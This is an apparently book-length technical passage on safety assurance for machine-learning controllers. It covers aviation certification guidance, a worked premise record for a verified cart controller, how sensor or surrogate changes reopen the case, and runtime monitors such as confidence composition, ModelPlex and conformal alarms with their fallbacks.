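In aviation, DO-333, the formal methods supplement to the software standard DO-178C, allows a proof to replace certain tests. The applicant must justify that the method is sound, and describe and justify the assumptions behind each analysis. An applicant who makes an assumption about the computer that runs the controller would therefore have to justify it as well as record it in an oval marked "A".

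Guidance for machine learning is less settled. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, has worked on the subject since 2019. Its main document is numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), a draft was open for comment from 1 August to mid-September 2025. The committee's presentation on *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE also plans a paper, with a target date of June 2027, on what the document lacks for reinforcement learning, the method that produced the F1/10 car's controllers.

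The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing regulations at the same time. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, with general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not responded. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA's latest concept paper, from June 2026, extends the work to reinforcement learning and to more advanced automation.

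Outside aviation, AMLAS offers guidance on assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, with a safety case pattern for each stage of a component's life. Bagheri and colleagues adopt its division between developing a component and deploying it. That division suits a controller or a glucose predictor. A surrogate used only for a proof is never deployed, so its safety case needs a claim about how well it matches the plant in place of the pattern's deployment claim.

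Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes a general expectation that engineers establish a model's limits and identify the situations in which confidence in it decreases. For a surrogate, this means stating a domain of validity.

### Four recommendations for reporting

Li and colleagues end their survey of assumptions with four recommendations. They address authors of papers, but the same information is useful in an assurance case:

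1. State whether the guarantee depends on the starting state. If it does, give the shape and size of the starting set, and show how the result changes with the size.
2. State the conditions on sensing and perception, such as limits on noise, lost readings and delay, and show what happens as they become tighter or looser.
3. Give basic figures for neural components, such as Lipschitz bounds, calibration errors and the limits of the operating domain.
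4. Report random uncertainty in a fixed form that separates the collection of data from the operation of the machine.

They also ask benchmark designers to vary the starting states, the sensing quality and the neural component one at a time, to show which of them a result depends on.

The form they propose for the fourth recommendation is

$$\Pr_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\Pr_{\Omega}[\text{guarantee}] \ge 1-\alpha\Big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

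Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of data and $\Omega$ the chance events of a run. The number $\alpha$ is the share of runs in which the guarantee may fail, and $\delta$ is the risk that the data were misleading and the true share is higher.

Suppose the engineers record 399 runs of the cart and use a sensor bound at least as large as the largest error recorded. If more than 1 per cent of all runs exceeded the bound, the chance that 399 independent runs all stayed within it would be less than $0.99^{399}$, or 1.8 per cent. The engineers can therefore report $\alpha = 1$ per cent and $\delta = 1.8$ per cent. The conformal figure of $399/400$ for a new run does not fit the form, because it is an average over possible data sets.

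### A record for the cart

The record below states each premise of the cart's case so that a measurement or a check could refute it. The bounds come from the earlier calculation, with a centimetre added for the position of the wall and bumper. The position ranges are rounded outwards, and the dates and test results are invented.

| Premise | Statement | Bound | Domain of validity | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
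| Starting set | The cart is at rest, at the mark or on the far side of it from the wall | 0 to 0.1 m | every start | claim |
| Environment | The floor is dry and level, the load is within the limit, and nobody touches the cart | slope 0.2°, load 5 kg | the hall named in the contract | assumption |
| Sensing | Each reading lies near the true position | 0.02 m | −0.11 to 0.14 m, blinds closed | claim |
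| Deployed controller | For the same reading, the cart's computer gives nearly the same command as the verified network | 0.000001 m/s | readings from −0.13 to 0.16 m, software build 14 | claim |
| Actuation | The applied speed, averaged over a step, is near the command | 0.05 m/s | commands up to 0.08 m/s that change by at most 0.05 m/s per step, or 0.06 m/s from rest | claim |
| Model error | The next position is near the surrogate's prediction | 0.002 m per step | −0.11 to 0.14 m, applied speeds up to 0.13 m/s, conditions as under "Environment" | claim |
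| Between samples | The cart stays slow, and readings are at most 0.1 s apart | 0.2 m/s, hence 0.01 m | as for the model error | claim |
| Verifier arithmetic | The computed sets contain every position that the surrogate can reach | no shortfall | surrogate version 3, controller version 5, 20 steps | claim |
| Hazard | The wall and the tip of the bumper are where the drawing puts them | 0.01 m together | this wall, short bumper | claim |

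The gap after 20 steps is at most 0.103 metres. The hazard premise and movement between samples each add 0.01 metres, for a total of 0.123 metres. The wall is 0.15 metres from the mark, so 0.027 metres remain.

The rest of the record concerns the people and the evidence.

| Premise | Evidence and date | Responsible | Monitor | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting set | trial of the start procedure, 3 June 2026 | cart operator | reading between 0.02 and 0.08 m, wheels still | refuse to start |
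| Environment | none in this case | site owner | inspection before each shift | do not use the cart |
| Sensing | motion capture in 399 runs, 12 May 2026; largest error 0.017 m | sensor engineer | second sensor of equal accuracy; alarm above 0.04 m difference | switch off the motor |
| Deployed controller | rounding bound and comparison on 5,000 inputs, 2 June 2026 | software engineer | checksum of the network file | refuse to start |
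| Actuation | wheel encoder in the same runs; largest error 0.043 m/s | drive engineer | encoder against command | switch off the motor |
| Model error | motion capture in the same runs, plus sweeps across the domain; largest error 0.0017 m | modelling engineer | none on board; repeat the test every six months | withdraw the cart |
| Between samples | high-speed motion capture in the same runs; top speed 0.12 m/s | drive engineer | encoder and timer | switch off the motor |
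| Verifier arithmetic | check of the proof in exact fractions, 4 June 2026 | verification engineer | none during operation | withdraw the proof |
| Hazard | survey of wall and bumper, 3 June 2026 | safety engineer | inspection after any move | stop until a new survey |

Some entries follow from others. The starting premise allows positions from 0 to 0.1 metres, but the sensor may be wrong by up to 0.02 metres, so only readings from 0.02 to 0.08 metres guarantee a permitted start. The model error has no onboard monitor because a distance calculated from two sensor readings can be wrong by 0.04 metres, while the bound on the model error is 0.002 metres.

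The four premises about sensing, actuation, model error and movement between samples rely on the 399 runs. Each bound may fail in 1 per cent of runs, with a 1.8 per cent risk that the data were misleading. By the union bound, $\alpha$ is 4 per cent for all four together and $\delta$ is about 7.3 per cent. If the other five premises are true, the engineers can claim with 92 per cent confidence that the cart stays off the wall for two seconds in at least 96 per cent of runs like those recorded. The top-level claim should be this weaker one rather than "the cart never touches the wall", which the bounds alone might suggest.

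Li and colleagues' first recommendation is to ask what happens if the starting set changes. An initial error shrinks to 36 per cent of its size within 20 steps, so the remaining 2.7 centimetres of margin would cover a start up to 7 centimetres on the wrong side of the mark. From such a start the cart might leave the recorded domain, so the engineers would first have to extend the measurements to positions closer to the wall.

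### What a new sensor or a retrained surrogate reopens

Suppose the manufacturer switches to a cheaper sensor with an error of up to 5 centimetres. If an engineer changes only that number, the gap rises to 0.122 metres and the total to 0.142, so the claim appears to hold with 8 millimetres to spare.

The actuation premise, however, depends on how quickly the commands change. With the new sensor, two successive readings can be wrong by 5 centimetres in opposite directions, so the command can change by 0.059 m/s in one step, which is outside the recorded domain's limit of 0.05 m/s. The motor's lag then causes an error of about 6 millimetres per step instead of the permitted 5, which brings the total to 0.155 metres, past the wall. An analysis that varies only the sensor error would miss the added actuation error.

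The start check also fails, because only a reading of exactly 0.05 metres would guarantee a permitted start. The operator would need another method, such as a mechanical stop.

| Premise | New sensor | Retrained surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting set | reopen | keep |
| Environment | check the lighting conditions | keep |
| Sensing | reopen | keep |
| Deployed controller | check the range of readings | keep |
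| Actuation | reopen | keep |
| Model error | reopen | reopen |
| Between samples | reopen | keep |
| Verifier arithmetic | keep | reopen |
| Hazard | check the point that the sensor measures | keep |

All four premises that rely on the recorded runs need to be checked again with the new sensor, because the cart was steered using the old sensor in those runs. The surrogate is still accurate wherever it was accurate before, but the cart may now visit other positions, and the statistical claim covers only runs like the recorded ones.

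Storing these dependencies as data lets a program list the entries that a change affects, provided each entry names the sensor, software version and other premises it depends on. The program can't find a dependency that nobody entered, and engineers could easily overlook the one between the sensor and the motor. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025) provides a machine-readable version of GSN, and its January 2026 revision still follows version 3 of the standard.

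Retraining the surrogate takes less work, because the surrogate does not steer the cart. The 399 runs remain a fair sample of what the cart does, and the engineers can compare the new predictions with the old motion-capture data without driving the cart again. If they trained the surrogate on any of those runs, however, they need new ones for the comparison.

After retraining, the verifier has to produce a new proof about the new network, and somebody has to check it and add up the errors again. A more accurate surrogate does not always give a larger margin. Suppose retraining halves the model error to 1 millimetre per step but makes the network respond more steeply in places, so that the factor by which an old error carries over to the next step rises from 0.95 to 0.97. If the other numbers stay the same, the gap after 20 steps grows from 0.103 to 0.106 metres.

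## Can the premises be checked while the system runs?

The evidence in an assurance case describes a machine as it was when it was tested. Afterwards the wheels wear, a customer polishes the floor, and a software update increases the control computer's load. Such changes especially weaken statistical evidence, because it covers only runs like the recorded ones. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) call the evidence from their analysis conditional for a similar reason. They propose guards that detect inputs outside the proven conditions and trigger a fail-safe action.

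A runtime monitor is a program that runs beside the controller and checks whether a premise still appears to hold. It can use the sensor readings, the commands, a clock and any extra instruments on the machine, but not the plant's true state, which no instrument measures exactly.

### Which premises leave a trace?

| Premise | Check during operation | What the monitor compares |
|---|---|---|
| Actuation | direct | measured wheel speed with the command and the motor's limit |
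| Behaviour between samples | direct, with a fast instrument | speed with its limit, time since the last sample with the period |
| Deployed controller | mostly direct | the installed file with the verified one |
| Starting set | by inference | the first reading, less the sensor error, with the permitted range |
| Sensing | by inference | one sensor with another, or with earlier readings |
| Model error | by inference | the next reading with the surrogate's prediction |
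| Environment | in part | light, temperature or slope with the stated limits |
| Verifier arithmetic | none | |
| Hazard | none | |

A direct check uses a single instrument to measure the quantity in the premise, but it can still be wrong. For example, if a cart's wheels slip, the wheel encoder shows the motor following its commands perfectly even though the cart is sliding.

An inferred check has to separate several errors that appear in the same reading. If the cart is 3 cm from where the surrogate predicted, the error may come from the surrogate, the motor or the sensor. Each premise also allows some deviation.

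The last two rows concern the argument rather than the machine's behaviour. A run might happen to show that a reachable set is too small, but no number of uneventful runs can show that the verifier rounded safely. A monitor that compares positions with a drawing also cannot detect a shelf that is missing from the drawing. Zheng and colleagues warn that engineers cannot monitor every verified property, and that a monitor is valid only if its input signals represent the machine correctly.

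### Combining confidence in several premises

Inferred checks rarely give a clear yes or no, so Ruchkin and colleagues have each monitor output a confidence between 0 and 1. Their method, confidence composition, has three steps:

1. Verify the system under explicit assumptions, and write down a logical formula over them that is sufficient for safety. If the proof needs both assumptions, the formula is $A_1 \wedge A_2$ ("and"). If either of two redundant sensors is enough, it is $A_1 \vee A_2$ ("or").
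2. Build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it on recorded runs in which the engineers know whether the assumption held.
3. Combine the monitors' outputs with a function that suits the formula. For "and", the simplest choice is to multiply them.

A monitor is calibrated if its numbers match frequencies: of all the moments when it outputs 0.9, the assumption should hold in 90 per cent. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the output $M$ and the true frequency. For safety, an output that is too high is worse than one that is too low, so Ruchkin and colleagues also define a conservative calibration error, which records only the worst overstatement:

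$$\max_{p}\,\big[\,p - P(A \mid M = p)\,\big].$$

If the assumption holds only 70 per cent of the time when the monitor outputs 0.9, this error is at least 0.2. If the error is zero or negative, the monitor never overstates the probability that the assumption holds.

To calibrate a monitor, they replace each output $m$ by

$$m' = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(c \log\frac{m}{1-m} + d\big)}$$

and choose $c$ and $d$ to fit the recorded runs. With $c = -1$ and $d = 0$ nothing changes, and with $d = 1$ an output of 0.9 drops to 0.77. A weight in the fitting procedure lets the engineer penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence.

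### What the theorems require

The main theorem bounds the average error when the combined confidence is used to predict safety. The bound is the sum of three numbers: the chance that a real run is safe but the model cannot produce it, the chance that a run is safe but violates the assumptions, and the combined monitor's calibration error for the formula. The first two matter because low confidence counts as an error when a run turns out safe for reasons outside the proof.

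The conservative version has weaker requirements. If the assumptions are sufficient for safety, the probability that the system is safe is at least the probability that they hold. A monitor that overestimates the probability of the assumptions holding by at most 0.1 therefore overestimates the probability of safety by at most 0.1.

Both theorems assume that the combined monitor is calibrated, which is hard to guarantee when its confidence is the product of the individual monitors' confidences. The available bounds cover two assumptions, which must be independent given the combined confidence, and even then the bounds are loose. If the product is $p$, each factor is at least $p$, so for two perfectly calibrated monitors the theorem guarantees only that both assumptions hold with probability at least $p^2$. With a combined confidence of 0.5, the true probability may be as low as 0.25.

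Multiplying the confidences also assumes that the premises fail independently. A shared cause makes the product too low, as with the premise probabilities, but the product can also be too high. If the sensor premise and the wheel premise each hold on half of all days, and the monitors correctly output 0.5 for both, the product is 0.25. But if low sun dazzles the sensor on every dry day and the wheels slip on every wet day, the true probability that both premises hold is zero. With a shared cause it could be 0.5, so no formula that uses only the two confidences can be right in both cases. Engineers need either an argument about what causes the failures or recordings of both premises in the same runs.

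### The mountain car and the underwater vehicle

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems, each with two assumptions that both had to hold. In Mountain Car, the car had to reach the top of its hill within 110 steps. One monitor estimated whether the starting position and the sensor noise lay within the verified range, and the other tested whether the last six observations fitted the verified model. In some runs the hill was steeper than that model allowed. They recorded 2,002 runs with 196,449 monitor outputs.

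The underwater vehicle followed a pipeline and had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from it for the next 30 seconds. In a third of the runs, a fin could get stuck and limit the vehicle's turns. A detailed simulator stood in for the real vehicle, while the verified model was a simpler linear one. The experiment had 194 runs and 3,880 outputs in total.

The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety itself, averaged over 20 random splits of the data into tuning and testing halves. "Overstatement" is the conservative calibration error. "Ranking" is the chance that the monitor assigns higher confidence to a safe moment than to an unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5.

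| Monitor | Car: average error | Car: overstatement | Car: ranking | Vehicle: average error | Vehicle: overstatement | Vehicle: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State only | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.699 | 0.111 | 0.316 | 0.796 |
| Model fit only | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.674 | 0.239 | 0.317 | 0.659 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.784 | 0.107 | 0.184 | 0.821 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.467 | 0.742 | 0.188 | 0.417 | 0.807 |
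| Logistic regression | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.764 | 0.079 | 0.143 | 0.829 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.328 | 0.572 | 0.760 | 0.140 | 0.220 | 0.917 |

The product of the two monitors' outputs ranked moments better than either monitor alone and overstated safety much less. Logistic regression was calibrated about as well or better, but it learns from recordings of both monitors and both assumptions together, whereas the product lets separate teams build and tune their monitors.

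When the assumptions failed, only 18 per cent of the car's runs and 6 per cent of the vehicle's were safe, so an alarm about a failed assumption usually meant an unsafe run.

An overstatement of 0.18 is still large for a safety decision, because a confidence of 0.9 could mean a true chance of 0.72. Penalising overconfidence more heavily removed the product's overstatement for the vehicle but raised its average error from 0.107 to 0.31. For the car, it barely changed the overstatement, because the model-fit monitor became more overconfident when its output was above 0.9. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such a confidence as an early warning rather than as the final judgment on safety.

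The theorem about products explains little of this success. With the largest calibration errors measured for the car's two monitors, 0.157 and 0.322, the theorem's bound on the product's average error for the formula exceeds 0.53, while the measured error was 0.087. The evidence for the method therefore comes mainly from the two simulations, in which the experimenters chose the faults and built monitors suited to them.

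### Does the observed motion fit the verified model?

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives a yes-or-no check from the verified model instead of estimating a probability. Its example is a water tank with level $x$ and maximum $m$. A controller chooses the inflow $f$ at least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds, and the proof requires $f \le (m - x)/\varepsilon$ so that the tank cannot overflow before the next decision.

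A monitor that simply checked $x \le m$ would raise the alarm when the water was already on the floor. ModelPlex instead begins with a logical formula which states that at least one run of the model leads from the previous measurements to the current ones. A theorem prover simplifies this formula offline. What it can prove in advance drops out, and the remaining arithmetic becomes the monitor. With a plus sign for the current values and $t^+$ for the time since the last decision, the check is

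$$-1 \le f^+ \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}, \qquad x^+ = x + f^+ t^+, \qquad 0 \le t^+ \le \varepsilon, \qquad x,\, x^+ \ge 0.$$

A computer can evaluate this check quickly. Mitsch and Platzer use interval arithmetic so that rounding cannot make a check pass when it should fail.

The method produces three monitors that act at different moments. Take a tank with $m = 10$, a current level of 9.8 and half a second between decisions:

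- The controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the valve. It passes an inflow of 0.4 and replaces an inflow of 1 with a safe default.
- The model monitor checks the result. If the valve lets in 0.6 instead of 0.4, the level reaches 10.1. The monitor detects the mismatch, but the tank has overflowed.
- The prediction monitor allows in advance for a stated deviation. If the inflow may exceed the command by 0.1, it passes only commands up to 0.3.

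If every model check so far has succeeded, the theorem guarantees that the tank is safe now, but not that it will stay safe for the next half second, because a valve that worked a moment ago can stick. The prediction monitor covers the next step only by assuming a limit on the deviation. If the valve exceeds the command by 0.2, the tank overflows even after a successful check. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) also looks ahead by verifying during operation that a neural safety certificate holds over a short horizon. Any such prediction still needs a premise about how the plant will behave over that time.

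With a neural surrogate, an engineer could apply the same test by running the surrogate forward from every state compatible with the last reading and checking whether the new reading fits. The test would need the proof's bounds on sensing, actuation and model error, and it would check them only in combination.

### Slow drift and noisy readings

The equation $x^+ = x + f^+t^+$ never holds exactly for real readings. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, therefore check whether some pair of true values, each within the sensor error of its reading, fits the model. For the cart that holds its position at a mark 0.15 m from a wall, two successive readings $y_k$ and $y_{k+1}$ pass if

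$$|y_{k+1} - y_k - 0.1\,u_k| \;\le\; 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.005 + 0.002 \;=\; 0.047 \text{ m}.$$

The terms on the right allow for errors in each sensor reading, the motor and the surrogate. An otherwise accurate sensor that drifts by 4 cm per step passes this check every time, and after five steps its reading is off by 20 cm. Mitsch and Platzer prove that with a sensor error of $\Delta$, the true value can deviate from the predicted one by up to $2\Delta(n+1)$ after $n$ successful checks, which is 84 cm for $\Delta = 2$ cm and 20 checks.

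The proposed remedy is a rolling estimate, an interval that contains every true value compatible with the whole history. The monitor uses the model to move the interval forward and narrows it with each new reading. If the interval becomes empty, some premise has failed. In the flight example, an aircraft measures another's constant speed of 0.5 with an error of up to 0.1. The pairwise check misses a two-step drift and raises the alarm only at the third step, when the reading jumps, but the rolling check detects the drift itself.

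The theorem covers estimates whose interval never widens, but the cart's interval has to widen by 7 mm at each step before the next reading narrows it, because the combined error of the motor and the surrogate can be that large. Suppose the cart moves exactly as predicted and only the sensor drifts. If it drifts by 20 mm per step, the alarm comes after 4 steps, when the sensor is wrong by 8 cm. At 10 mm per step, the alarm comes after 14 steps, when the error is 14 cm. A drift of 7 mm per step never triggers the alarm, because a working sensor on a cart whose motor is slightly off could produce the same readings.

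### When the monitor depends on the faulty sensor

All these guarantees assume that the sensor works within its specification. Mitsch and Platzer rely on sensor fusion, which combines several sensors, to remove faulty readings first. A constant offset passes even the rolling check, because it cancels between readings just as it does in the cart's training log. The racing car's missing LiDAR reflections would similarly cause errors in any monitor that used the same scan to locate the walls.

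Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, encounter this difficulty with an aircraft that taxis by camera. They compute which sequences of outputs from the vision network keep the aircraft on the taxiway, and a monitor could reject all others. But whether an output is acceptable depends on the aircraft's actual position, which is unavailable during operation and is why the aircraft needs the network. They therefore also derive a check that uses only the network's estimates. This check must reject every sequence that would be dangerous for some possible position, so it also rejects more sequences that are harmless.

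A second sensor helps if it fails for different reasons, but the error the proof must allow for then depends on the alarm threshold. Two healthy sensors on the cart, each accurate to 2 cm, can differ by 4 cm, so a lower threshold would cause false alarms. With a threshold of 4 cm, if one sensor fails and the healthy one is 2 cm off in the same direction, the failed sensor can be wrong by 6 cm before the alarm sounds.

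The cart's proof assumes a sensing error of at most 2 cm. With 6 cm, the bound on the gap after 20 steps rises from 0.103 to 0.128 m. From step 16 on, the cart could be more than 0.11 m on the wall side of the mark, where nobody has measured the model error, so the safety argument does not cover those steps. The engineers can fix this by measuring the model error closer to the wall and repeating the calculation for 6 cm, or by fitting a more accurate second sensor. Until then, the absence of an alarm from the monitor does not show that the sensing premise holds.

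### Alarms calibrated on successful runs

Some recent monitors use no model of the plant and instead learn to detect failures from recordings. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) monitors robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A network gives each moment a failure score, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold that varies over the run. Conformal inference sets the thresholds from successful runs held out from training. If a new successful run resembles those, the chance of a false alarm at any point in the run is at most a chosen $\alpha$.

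This guarantee limits false alarms, not missed failures. A detector that produced random scores could satisfy it with $\alpha = 5$ per cent and would miss at least 95 per cent of failures. Experiments are needed to measure how many failures the monitor catches and how early, and the results depend on which failures the experimenters tried. Even with the guarantee, false alarms can be a problem. On a cart that makes 200 runs a day, a limit of 5 per cent still permits an average of ten unnecessary stops a day, and the operator may soon disable the monitor.

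*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor designed to warn test pilots before a manoeuvre becomes unsafe. The monitor predicts the aircraft's motion, compares the prediction with recorded cases and calibrates the result by conformal inference. Its early warning addresses a weakness of many monitors, which can raise a correct alarm too late to be useful. The paper presents the work as a proof of concept.

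### Can the cart still stop?

Most monitors hand control to a fallback when they raise an alarm. In the Simplex architecture, a simple verified controller takes over from a more capable unverified one. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex with Simplex and notes that ModelPlex checks the plant as well as the controller.

A fallback can correct a bad command more fully than a physical deviation. The monitor can discard a bad command before it reaches the motor, but a physical deviation has already happened when the sensors detect it. Mitsch and Platzer's theorem about such deviations shows that the system would have stayed safe if the fallback had intervened when the deviation began, but a monitor can only trigger the fallback after that. The theorem also assumes that the plant follows the model while the fallback is in control. If the alarm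 sounded because the wheels are slipping, that assumption also fails for a fallback that relies on braking.

For the cart, the fallback is to switch off the motor. Suppose the motor driver fails and sends the cart towards the wall at 0.5 m/s. Once every 0.1 seconds, a monitor compares the wheel speed with the command. If the fault begins just after a check, the cart travels

- 0.05 m before the next check,
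- 0.01 m while the monitor takes 0.02 seconds to cut the power,
- 0.05 m while it coasts to a halt, if its speed decays with the motor's time constant of 0.1 seconds.

That makes the stopping distance 0.11 m. Engineers often require several failed checks in a row to avoid false alarms. Waiting for three adds 0.2 seconds and increases the stopping distance to 0.21 m. The wall is 0.15 m from the mark, or 0.14 m after allowing 1 cm for possible errors in where the drawing places the wall and the bumper.

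| Position when the fault begins | Distance left | Alarm at the first failed check | Alarm at the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m on the far side of the mark | 0.24 m | stops 0.13 m short | stops 0.03 m short |
| at the mark | 0.14 m | stops 0.03 m short | hits the wall |
| 0.10 m on the wall side | 0.04 m | hits the wall | hits the wall |

The proof allows the cart to be up to 0.103 m on the wall side, which leaves 0.037 m. A faster monitor would not be enough from there. Even with a hundred checks a second, the cart would travel 0.065 m, and coasting alone would carry it more than the remaining 0.037 m.

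Limiting the motor's speed works better. If the hardware cannot drive the cart faster than 0.15 m/s, the original monitor stops it within 0.033 m. The controller never commands more than 0.08 m/s, so the limit does not affect normal operation. However, the engineers would have to add the limit to the case as a claim with its own evidence.
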